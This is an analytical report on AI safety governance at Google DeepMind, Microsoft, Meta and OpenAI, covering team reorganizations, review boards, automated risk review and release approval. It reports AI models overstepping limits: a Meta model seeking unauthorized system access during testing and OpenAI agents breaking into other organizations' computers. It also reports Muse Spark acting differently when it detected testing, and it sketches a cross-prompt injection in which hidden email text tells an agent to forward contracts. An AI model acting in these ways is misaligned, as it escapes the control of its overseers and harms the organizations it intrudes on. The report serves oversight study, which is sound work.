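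According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, but that his "primary focus" was a clear path to delivering the Gemini roadmap. Any new head of the lab would probably have said something similar, but he now leads the unit that houses the Launch Review forum, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the forum or the responsibility staff in their memos.

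### About 90 people leave the laboratory

Later that month Erin Woo of *The Wall Street Journal* reported on an internal email announcing that the AI responsibility team would move to Global Affairs. The move was part of a wider reorganization planned for early September, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

The team tests whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically, according to the summary of Woo's report in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026). The team may include some of the researchers who arrived from Google Research in 2024, but the two groups are not necessarily the same.

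Google said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products, which is a reasonable aim. Trust and Safety was already in Global Affairs in 2024. If it is still there, the people who test models and the people who review products now share a parent division. A tester who learns that a model flatters distressed users could then warn the people reviewing the Gemini app without going through the lab's managers.

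Staff told their managers that the move would weaken their independence and give them a narrower view of what the Gemini teams were building. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports fears that they would become worse at detecting threats. Some asked to join research groups that were staying in the laboratory, and Google refused. People who test models are well placed to know how much they learn from working beside the builders, though these staff may also have had ordinary reasons for wanting to stay, such as interesting colleagues or the laboratory's prestige.

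Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that other safety teams, working on model behavior, privacy and security, would remain in the laboratory. The transferred staff would keep their access to the laboratory's computing resources. The article is an unsigned news summary, which is thin evidence for details this important. If it is right, Google has divided its safety staff, with some inside the laboratory and others outside it.

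All these accounts date from around the time of the announcement, so the staff's objections are predictions. If testers began receiving new models later than before, or only in finished form, that would be an early sign that the objections were right. Resignations would be harder to interpret, because prominent researchers were already leaving.

### Independence from whom

By the definition used here, staff gained some independence by leaving the unit whose models they test, so it seems odd that they would complain of losing it. If Global Affairs now sets their pay and budget, the head of the laboratory can no longer punish them for an unwelcome finding. But Global Affairs has to defend Google before lawmakers and the public, and an unwelcome finding can make that harder.

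Suppose a researcher on the team finds that some lonely users become more withdrawn after months of talking to Gemini. In the AI lab, the finding is awkward because fixing the problem might delay the next model. In Global Affairs, a delay matters less, but legislators or plaintiffs could cite a written study. The researcher's new superiors might support the fix but discourage the study, or ask for milder wording.

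The conflict would be smaller for weapons testing. If a Google model helped somebody make a nerve agent, the company's lobbyists would suffer as much as anyone else at Google. Global Affairs might be stricter than the laboratory, because it gets less of the credit for a successful launch and does much of the work after a scandal. So the transfer could strengthen the team's weapons testing while weakening the other half of its work.

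In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former employee describes sending Hassabis a proposal before Google signed an AI contract with the Pentagon. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who, by the former employee's account, did not act on it before Google signed. This is one side of a dispute about a contract, told by someone who resigned over it, and it is weak evidence of how Global Affairs would treat test results. It does show that direct access to a chief executive achieves little if the chief executive hands the matter to people who do not act on it.

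Testers who move out of the laboratory may lose access to information as well as computing power. They need to know which models are coming, what the builders recently changed and whom to ask about an odd result. Inside the laboratory, they could learn much of this in conversation. From outside, they may need formal rights to it, like the Pentagon testing director's right to see any record the job requires. Without such rights, they might have to rely on the laboratory's own summaries.

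The first move, in 2024, gave responsibility researchers better access but made them dependent on the laboratory. The second ends that dependence for about 90 people, but it probably reduces their access and puts them in a division with different reasons to dislike bad news. Whether the exchange was worthwhile depends mostly on the Launch Review forum. If the transferred team has a vote there, or if the forum cannot approve a model without the team's test results, Google has given a more independent group some power over releases. If only laboratory staff still sit on the forum, the testers who left can object more freely than before, but the forum's members no longer have to listen to them.

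## Microsoft: central rules with reviewers in the product groups

One office at Microsoft sets the company's AI rules, and staff in its product groups apply them. This is a federated arrangement like the Pentagon's, but Microsoft's central office also reviews the riskiest uses itself, whichever team built them.

### The structure in 2026

The central body is the Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft created in 2019 and which is headed by Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer. The rules are in the Responsible AI Standard, which more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). For the first time, the Standard has a chapter on AI applications Microsoft gets from other companies. Teams must assess these applications and record them in an internal registry. This addresses the problem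 the IRS had with ID.me, although a team still has to know a product contains AI before it can record it.

The Responsible AI Council oversees the program and meets quarterly. Its members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and other parts of the business. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, leads it with Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer and executive vice president of AI. They are senior enough to settle most disputes, but Scott also has a strong interest in getting AI to customers.

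Under the vice presidents, division-level leaders carry out policy changes, and "champions" in the product groups help engineers follow the Standard day to day. Champions are well placed to hear about problems early. Microsoft says they provide expertise and support but does not say they can stop a launch, so a champion who objects to one presumably has to persuade a manager or escalate.

The board of directors follows the program through its Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which regularly hears from the responsible AI leaders about progress and risks. But those leaders run the program, and in the three-lines model the directors would also hear from internal auditors who do not run it.

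This description omits an older body, Aether. Microsoft formed it in 2017 as an internal committee of researchers, engineers and policy staff to advise its leaders on difficult questions about AI. Aether may still exist, but Microsoft no longer presents it as one of the main parts of its governance.

### One sensitive use, from notification to release

The central office focuses on what Microsoft calls sensitive uses, meaning systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft says in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* filing, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, that sensitive uses must be reported to the Office of Responsible AI and go through extra governance steps.

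Copilot Cowork, an AI agent, went through this process before its release in 2026. It qualified for review because it can act on a user's behalf by sending emails, attaching files and scheduling meetings. The office's Sensitive Uses team and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified the main risks, including "cross-prompt injection", in which somebody hides instructions in material the agent will read. For example, an email from a stranger could contain invisible text telling Cowork to forward the user's contracts.

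The product team then tested Cowork against these risks and added safeguards. Cowork asks the user before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. It can open only what the user can open, warns the user about suspected injection attempts, and refuses to evaluate individual employees' performance. Microsoft released it to a limited group in late March and to customers generally in June.

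This division of work makes sense because the central reviewers know how people have attacked other agents and the product team knows what Cowork can do. But the product team ran the tests that would help decide whether its own product could launch. Microsoft reports that the tests showed "a higher degree of resistance" but doesn't say compared with what.

The case study also omits who approved the release and whether that person could have refused. It does not separate the safeguards the reviewers demanded, which may include the rule about asking permission, from those the product team had already planned.

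Copilot Health is a clearer example of what can happen when central reviewers and a product team talk through a risk. They worried that the assistant would answer medical questions without knowing enough about the user. For example, someone with calf pain might not mention a recent long-haul flight, which can make a blood clot more likely. The team designed the assistant to ask follow-up questions, had more than 250 clinicians help evaluate it, and in May 2026 opened it only to selected adults in the United States.

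### Many cases, few published outcomes

The Sensitive Uses team received more than 450 cases between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly twice its earlier average of about 240 a year. It has received just over 1,900 in total since 2019. The cases have also changed. DIGIT reported that 77 percent of the team's consultations in 2024 concerned generative AI. In the latest year, more than 30 percent of cases involved agents or similar systems, and nearly 30 percent involved custom systems for particular customers.

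In the same year, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features, or about 48 a week, went through a separate process. Microsoft describes them in one place as having "pre-release reviews" and in another as cases submitted for expert "guidance". Only the first description suggests that anyone could block a product.

To handle the volume, Microsoft sorts cases automatically. Employees answer a few factual questions, and software uses the answers to assign requirements that match the level of risk. This should keep reviews of simple products from delaying reviews of dangerous ones. However, the people answering want to launch their products, and a wrong answer could subject a risky product to too few requirements. Microsoft has added quality checks, and it would be useful for the company to publish how often they raise a case's risk level.

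Microsoft breaks down its 450 cases by technology and by customers' industries, but not by whether reviewers approved, changed or refused them. In 2023 it said it had declined to build and deploy specific AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*. So the process has sometimes stopped projects, but we can't judge how strict it is without knowing how many of the 1,900 cases were refused. We also can't tell whether the growth in cases has created a bottleneck without knowing the number of reviewers or the waiting times.

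Microsoft publishes more about problems that people find after release. Its security response center received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Many of those cases turned out not to involve a vulnerability, so the total doesn't measure how many reviews failed. However, one fault that reached customers despite the checks before release let attackers use Copilot to read files without leaving a trace in the audit log that customers rely on. Outside researchers discovered the fault. Microsoft searched 90 million log entries, found no evidence that anyone had exploited it, and fixed it.

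### The ethics and society team

Until March 2023, Microsoft also had a team called ethics and society, whose members worked with product designers to turn the company's principles into features. Microsoft closed it during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the team had about 30 people in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers, and about seven after a reorganization in October 2022.

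Former members of the ethics and society team told Platformer that product teams often read the Office of Responsible AI's principles but could not see how to apply them, and that their own team had shown them how. Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the central office.

The two sides also disagreed about Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from descriptions. The team had warned that the tool could harm artists by imitating their styles, and had proposed blocking the names of living artists. Employees said Microsoft did not adopt their proposals before it began testing the tool in some countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool to address their concerns.

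A larger total number of staff would not settle the dispute, because 300 champions with other jobs may not have time for work that 30 full-time specialists in the ethics of new products can do. But a champion in the Excel team is there every day, while a small separate team can work on only a few products at once. To show that it had kept the expertise, Microsoft would need to publish how many hours its champions spend on this work and what happened to the projects that the ethics and society team was advising.

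The timing supports the critics somewhat. According to Platformer, a Microsoft vice president told the team after the October cut that Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft shrank the team just as its products were about to change faster than they had in years. But the layoffs affected the whole company, and there is no evidence that the closure caused a particular harm.

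### The Deployment Safety Board and the India test

OpenAI's models also had a separate review. Microsoft (2023) told the British government before its AI Safety Summit that the two companies had set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. They agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in another product. Microsoft said they had used this process for several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released publicly in March 2023.

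In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, gave *The New York Times* a less flattering account, which the *NZ Herald* republished. He said he had been told that Microsoft began testing a version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

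Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesperson, denied this. He said that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models, and that Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had approved it.

Later accounts mostly support Kokotajlo. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews, that Microsoft ran the test against OpenAI's advice, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. The Madhyamam article adds that Microsoft later confirmed the use of GPT-4. The next month, according to TechCrunch, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified in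 Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that Bing had used a version of GPT-4 in India before the board evaluated it.

Microsoft very probably tested GPT-4 on the Indian public without the board's approval. Some of the accounts of this test may come from the same sources, and Kokotajlo was repeating what others had told him, but court testimony and an apparent reversal by Microsoft outweigh Shaw's denial.

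The denial may have been an honest mistake. Microsoft said in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, using earlier models, according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. If engineers added GPT-4 to a test that was already running, some people at Microsoft may not have known. The engineers may have seen the change as an update to an experiment rather than a release that needed the board's review.

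Any central review that relies on teams to submit their work has this weakness. The board could examine only what the Bing team submitted, so the team could avoid review by not submitting a model. The Bing team also worked at a different company from the OpenAI staff who had concerns about the model. Review would have been harder to bypass if Microsoft's computers had been set up to block public use of a new model until its approval was recorded.

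If *The New Yorker* is right, Microsoft knew about OpenAI's objection before the test, so ignorance was only part of the problem. Lokmat Times (2023), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, likewise reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because of its inaccurate and strange answers. People who could have waited received these warnings and chose to proceed.

The test revealed a real fault, but apparently nobody acted on it. On November 23, 2022, a user complained about Bing's chatbot in a public Microsoft support thread. The conversation closely resembled the hostile ones that embarrassed Microsoft after it launched the chatbot more widely in February 2023. The programmer Simon Willison guessed on his blog that the thread was so confusing that nobody had escalated it. If he is right, a review by the board might have helped simply by making someone responsible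 for collecting complaints.

Campbell testified that the model itself was not a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". This case set a poor precedent, since Kokotajlo's account suggests that bypassing the board had no consequences. Microsoft does not mention the board in its 2026 description of how it reviews AI before release, so it is unclear whether the board still operates.

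### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft now builds more of its own models. Its Microsoft AI division, formed in 2024 under DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, made the image generators MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2. It also made MAI-Thinking-1, a general-purpose reasoning model that reached public preview in August 2026.

The division does much of its own safety testing. For MAI-Image-1, its staff tested the model without safeguards, added filters, and tested it again. They noticed that prompts like "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce unrequested pictures of children, so they made the filters stricter, accepting that this would block some harmless pictures. After the launch, they built their own platform for finding safety faults to complement Microsoft's central testing.

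A second, central review of MAI-Image-2 changed what Microsoft released. The model's evaluators had reviewed more than 2,000 of its pictures, judged the risk low, and kept the existing safeguards. Before Microsoft offered the model to outside developers through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, the team ran centralized evaluations and added further filters based on the results, including stricter ones for pictures of children. The earlier judgment may still have been right, because developers may use a model in riskier ways than Bing's users do.

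Central review of models predates these systems. In 2024 it covered every flagship OpenAI model that Microsoft offered through its cloud service and every release of Phi, its small-model family, according to *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025). The most capable models must also meet Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, which covers dangers such as weapons and loss of human control. Microsoft says that "assessment teams" reviewed MAI-Image-2's results at each checkpoint, but it does not say who manages those teams or whether the teams could overrule Suleyman's division.

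Microsoft now has a large model builder in-house, Microsoft AI, but its AI development as a whole remains dispersed. When the company relied on OpenAI, its main model builder was outside the company. It may now be concentrating its work on large general-purpose models in Microsoft AI, but Microsoft Research also makes models, including Fara-7B, which operates a computer for its user. Product groups combine models from Microsoft and other companies, and other teams build custom systems for customers.

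The change does remove one kind of independence. OpenAI's staff could object to Microsoft's plans for GPT-4 without risking being fired by Microsoft, though the company ignored them. No partner has the same reason to object to Microsoft's own MAI models. Microsoft has hired outside firms to test its systems and signed agreements with the American and British governments' AI testing institutes. These outside testers could partly restore the lost independence if they see a model early enough and Microsoft has to wait for their findings.

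## Meta: a dispersed team and automated risk reviews

Meta built much of its central review office because a regulator ordered it to, whereas Microsoft set up its own by choice. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, fined Meta, then called Facebook, $5 billion for violating an earlier privacy order. The settlement also specified who had to review what. Since then Meta has broken up a team of AI specialists, put its leading model-builders in one laboratory, and automated much of its routine risk review.

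### The review a regulator ordered

Under the settlement, Meta must examine the privacy risks of every new or changed product, service or practice and keep a written record of each review. The law firm Hunton notes that the review must happen before the change takes effect. An FTC fact sheet describes checks on the people who run these reviews. A committee of independent directors oversees the privacy program. An outside assessor examines it without relying solely on what managers say, and meets the directors privately. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify that the company is complying, and a false certification exposes him to civil and criminal penalties.

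Few of the reviewers described so far have this much protection. The private meetings give directors a second way to hear bad news, which managers cannot block. But the order covers privacy, and a chatbot that encourages a teenager to stop eating may not break any privacy rule. The fact sheet also doesn't give the assessor or the FTC a vote on individual launches.

Meta kept that power inside the company. According to the 2024 version of its *Privacy progress update*, privacy experts from several departments assessed each project and decided what had to change before launch. If they and the product team disagreed, they had to escalate the matter to product and policy leaders and ultimately to Zuckerberg. Meta's job advertisement *Privacy Program Manager, AI Product* lists legal, public policy, product marketing and security staff as partners in the reviews and gives consensus as the goal.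 Meta was averaging 1,200 reviews a month. By the end of 2023, more than 3,000 people worked mainly on privacy, up from a few hundred four years earlier.

The human system had faults too. The FTC later used the assessor's June 2021 report on the first six months to argue that the program was not "effective". Meta (2024) replied that the agency was treating individual gaps as proof that the whole program had failed. Whoever was right, automated review should be compared with this imperfect process.

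### The Responsible AI team

Meta also had specialists who looked beyond privacy. It closed one such group, the Responsible Innovation team, in September 2022, as Fortune (2022) reported. Another, the Responsible AI team, worked on preventing harm from the company's AI. Meta said in its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response*, written for a summit in early November 2023, that it continued "to invest in our Responsible AI Team". Later that month, the news site The Information reported that Meta had split up the team. Most members went to the generative AI group and some to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023).

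According to *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, the generative AI group reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, and trained models for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. So most of the specialists joined a unit that built what they had been examining, as some of Google's specialists did the following spring.

Meta spokesman Jon Carvill said the team's former members would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. He also said the change would help Meta meet future needs. In *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team*, McKay acknowledged that the change might bring responsible practices closer to product development but doubted that this could replace a dedicated team's oversight. ITPro reported the break-up alongside similar cuts at X and Microsoft.

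Meta lost a group whose main job was to look for harm, but probably not a veto, since none of these accounts describes the team as able to block a release. The manager of a chatbot team three weeks from a launch may want a fairness researcher to help with the launch instead of looking for harm. The number of former members still doing safety work a year later would be better evidence of the break-up's effect than the company's assurances or the critics' doubts.

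### The questionnaire and the instant decision

In 2025 Meta began to change the central review itself. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. People had previously done almost all of them.

Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project and usually gets an "instant decision", which lists the risks and the requirements the team has to meet. The team must verify that it has met them before launch. People still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk or those whose teams want more feedback. But human review is no longer the default, and according to the documents, product teams choose whether a project gets it.

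Suppose Instagram wants an AI feature that summarizes group chats. The team tells the review software that the feature reads private messages, and the software returns the rules for storing them. If the people who wrote the rules didn't consider messages that the sender later deletes, the summary may preserve them, and the team can still truthfully report that it has met every requirement.

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, objected to the story's description of the change. "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta," he told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He said that software applies decisions people write down in advance, and that anything it flags or has no rule for goes to a person. But he confirmed the questionnaire and the instant decision, so the disagreement is partly about wording. If a rule that an employee wrote in January clears a product in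 June, a human did make the decision. But nobody looked at the product, so nobody could notice anything unexpected about it.

Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions". According to the documents, it was considering automation in AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both can be true, because each of these areas has plenty of low-risk cases, but then it matters a great deal who decides which cases are low-risk.

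Zvika Krieger, who directed responsible innovation at Meta until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and have little incentive to become experts. Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger said that some self-assessments in the past had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". A former executive expected more harm to reach the public, and a current employee close to the reviews called the plan "fairly irresponsible".

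Some of these critics had done the work that Meta was automating, so they understood it but also had a grievance. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, was more favourable. She thought a company that wanted both speed and quality would need more AI, provided people checked it. Meta said it audits the automated decisions on projects that no person assesses.

### Fewer reviewers, one laboratory

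In October 2025 Michel Protti, who oversaw product compliance and privacy at Meta, told his staff that the company needed fewer people because of automation. Meta cut more than 100 jobs in the risk organization, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which drew on *The New York Times*. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* suggests that the affected teams handled the FTC settlement. AI would now review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review updates with "high or novel risk".

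Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, describes the result as a company-wide program for privacy, safety and security. AI makes a first pass in most cases and experts double-check it. Protti does not say whether they check every case or a sample, or whether they check before launch. One clear advantage he describes over the old process is that the software can scan a proposal while engineers are still writing the code. Problems are much easier to fix then than in the week of the launch.

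The August 2026 version of Meta's *Privacy progress update* reports 1,800 reviews a month, 50% more than before. It omits the earlier passage about an expert team and escalation to the chief executive. That route may still exist, but reviewers can no longer point to a public promise of it. Meta now relies on hundreds of reusable requirements. Senior experts handle important decisions on products that the requirements may not cover, including some AI products, and the company then turns their decisions into new requirements. Each decision can therefore affect every later product of the same kind, whether it prevents a fault or lets one through.

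Meta concentrated its AI development while it was reducing human review. In May 2025 it split a large AI organization into smaller teams to speed up products, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). Within weeks it reversed course, investing $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hiring its head, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Lays Off 600 Employees in AI Division* (2025). Wang took charge of a new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The new organization cut 600 jobs in the same week that Meta laid off risk employees, leaving it with about 3,000 people, as Shibu (2025) reported in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. It released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

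Meta has since misjudged how much work its AI can take over. *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta explored cutting some teams by up to 60 percent in 2026, then cancelled a second round of layoffs because its AI agents underdelivered. This is a reason to want more than Meta's word that its automated risk reviews work. It does not show that they fail, because applying written rules to a questionnaire is easier than replacing most of a team.

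### Who approves a frontier model

Meta's most capable models go through a separate process, set out in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The framework covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the model a risk level before safeguards are added. Once the safeguards are in place, staff assess the remaining risk. One passage of the framework then lets either official ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release, but another requires the chief AI officer's approval.

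The passages conflict on whether the director can approve a model alone, but the director is in no position to overrule the chief AI officer, who supervises the director and controls the director's resources. When Meta released Muse Spark, the chief AI officer was Wang, who also ran the laboratory that built it. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) describes the model as part of a multibillion-dollar effort to catch up with rivals. So Wang, who had the authority to stop the release, had about as strong a reason to launch as anyone at Meta.

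Naming one person has the benefit of making it fairly clear who makes the final decision at Meta. Stelling and colleagues often could not tell this from AI companies' policies. New launches must also pass the company-wide risk review, an internal governance team periodically examines risk management, and the board oversees compliance. But the framework's description of these roles does not specify whether any of them can stop a model that the chief AI officer has approved.

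Meta is also developing a protocol for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish, with protection from retaliation. All reports will go to the internal governance team, the director and the chief AI officer. A complaint that the chief AI officer approved a model too early would therefore go to that same officer, and anonymity would not help the employee much if only a few people had seen the test result.

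Meta's own testers have reported results unfavorable to the company. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, written by Meta's safety and security teams, rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. After Meta added refusals, monitoring and ways to detect persistent misuse, it rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". The report also includes a finding by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that Muse Spark more often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested than any other model Apollo had examined. Meta's follow-up found that this affected the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them related to dangerous capabilities or the launch decision.

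This review was more than a formality, because it changed the product. It would have faced a harder test if a tester had wanted to delay Muse Spark by three months and Wang had not, but the report describes no such disagreement.

Approval before release also comes too late to prevent dangers that arise during testing. Meta usually tests for catastrophic risks on a version of the model without its safeguards. In August 2026, after a Meta model sought unauthorized access to a system during an evaluation, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked in a letter who at the company may approve running a model that refuses fewer cyberattack requests. The framework's governance rules specify who approves a deployment, but not who approves such a test.

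### Bottleneck or rubber stamp

Automation probably relieves a bottleneck for routine product changes. The queue calculation shows how badly a 50 percent rise in cases can hurt an already busy office, and software can apply a rule about deleting data as reliably as a person reviewing their fortieth form of the week. Automation may also help with difficult cases. If Meta did automate 90 percent of 1,800 monthly reviews, people would handle 180, compared with nearly 1,200 under the old system. Even with 100 fewer colleagues, the remaining experts could spend far more time on each case, unless auditing and writing rules now take up that time.

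A rubber stamp is most dangerous when a case looks routine but isn't. To use invented rates, if 36 of the 1,800 monthly reviews involved a serious hidden problem and the questionnaire sent 80 percent of those 36 to people, about seven a month would get an automated decision. Auditors who rechecked a random tenth of the automated cases would find fewer than one of those seven a month on average. A company could therefore audit honestly, find almost nothing and still release several harmful features a month.

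In July 2026 Meta let people use AI to edit photos that others had posted on public Instagram accounts, without asking the owners' explicit permission. Fortune (2026) reported that many users were outraged. By Meta's own account of its process, such a new use of AI should have gone to senior experts, but outsiders can't tell whether it did. If experts reviewed the feature, they approved it or managers overrode them, and automation was not to blame. If a questionnaire cleared it, the process failed to identify it as needing expert review.

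Different figures would test each kind of case:

| Kind of case | Probable effect of automation | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Change that existing rules cover | Shorter waits with little loss of care | Waiting times, and errors found in random audits, before and after |
| Unusual case that looks routine on the form | Rubber stamp | Share of randomly audited cases that experts would have reviewed themselves |
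| New or high-risk product | Better review, if enough experts remain | Expert hours per case, and the share changed, delayed or refused |
| Frontier model | Little, because a separate process decides | How often the director sought a delay, and what the chief AI officer did |

The FTC's outside assessor is entitled to all relevant privacy information, so it could already compare audit results from before and after the change. Europe may offer another comparison, because Allyn and Bond reported that decisions about products and data in the European Union would stay with Meta's Irish headquarters. If reviewers there keep finding problems in features that the automated process has cleared elsewhere, the questionnaire is missing those problems.

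## OpenAI: review bodies inside a single AI lab

OpenAI has always trained its main models in a single research organization, so the open question is where in the company safety review happens. Since 2023 it has set up an advisory group of employees, given a committee of directors the power to halt a release, and formed and disbanded several specialist safety teams. In 2026 its AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, and OpenAI's account of those weeks shows how far a warning could be passed along before anyone acted on it.

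### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's rules on severe risks are in its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. In that version, a Preparedness team tested models and a Safety Advisory Group reviewed the team's work. The chief executive, Sam Altman, appointed the group's members for a year at a time, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. Members needed his approval every year to keep their seats, so they were not independent of him, even if they knew the models well.

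OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, describes two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development too. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are adequate and can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its safeguards.

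Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. Suppose tests suggest that a new model could guide a beginner through making a dangerous virus, and the group wants another month to work on safeguards. Altman and his colleagues can agree to the delay or launch on schedule, subject to oversight by the directors' committee.

Executives also set the timetable. The Verge reported that in 2024 an unnamed OpenAI representative acknowledged that the company had squeezed its safety review of GPT-4o into a single week, and called this "just not the best way to do it". A spokesperson said that the launch "didn't cut corners". Both statements could be true if people worked very long hours, but reviewers with a week have little time to investigate an odd result and none to wait for a fix.

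### A committee that can halt a release

The directors' committee, called the Safety and Security Committee, began in May 2024 with both directors and staff as members. They included Altman, the chief scientist, and the heads of the Preparedness, safety systems, alignment and security teams. These people knew a great deal about the models, but they would have been reviewing their own work.

In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, left it. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

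In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as shareholders. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it, and the committee belongs to the Foundation's board. Under the terms in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation must have, within a year, at least two directors who are not on the corporation's board, including the committee's chair. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter can still attend all of the corporation's board meetings as an observer and see the information that board gets about AI safety decisions.

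Even critics of the restructuring think these terms matter. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calls the outcome a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal, because the nonprofit can approve or refuse safety and security decisions and can halt a model's release. In a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) emphasized the further concession that the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions.

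On paper, this is stronger than anything Google, Microsoft or Meta has described, because people outside management can stop a release. There is no publicly known case of the committee doing so. Executives may fix problems before the committee has to object, the committee may approve whatever they bring, or its members may have privately asked for a delay and got one.

The committee's access to information is weaker than its powers. According to OpenAI's 2024 description, company leaders brief it on the safety evaluations of major releases. Kolter's observer seat adds another source, but the directors he observes also get most of their information from executives. Internal auditors in the three-lines model have unrestricted access to people and data so that they don't have to depend on executives for information.

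### Safety teams that came and went

Below these bodies, OpenAI has repeatedly reorganized the specialists who study risk. In July 2023 it formed the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team lasted ten months, and its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that his researchers had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI said it was integrating the team's members more deeply into its other research.

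The AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared OpenAI and the wider world were for very capable AI. It disbanded in October 2024 when its head, Miles Brundage, left. Brundage gave a milder explanation than Leike had, saying he wanted to publish more freely and be more independent of the industry. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. A third group, Mission Alignment, worked to explain and promote the company's mission from September 2024 until early 2026. OpenAI described its closure as routine reorganization.

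None of these teams decided on releases, so closing them did not remove a veto. OpenAI's argument for integration resembles Google's argument for moving its responsibility researchers into the laboratory, and both moves have the drawback of making specialists depend on the people who build the models. Leike complained specifically about computing power. A central laboratory controls how all of its computing power is allocated, so a safety team that is refused it cannot get it elsewhere in the company.

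The Preparedness team survived, but Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported on the departure of its head in April 2025. By then only two of the five technical leaders on the original Safety and Security Committee, the head of security and the chief scientist, still had the same or similar jobs at OpenAI. Some turnover is normal at a fast-growing company, but informal warnings depend on people knowing whom to tell, and that person kept changing at OpenAI.

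### The break-in at Hugging Face

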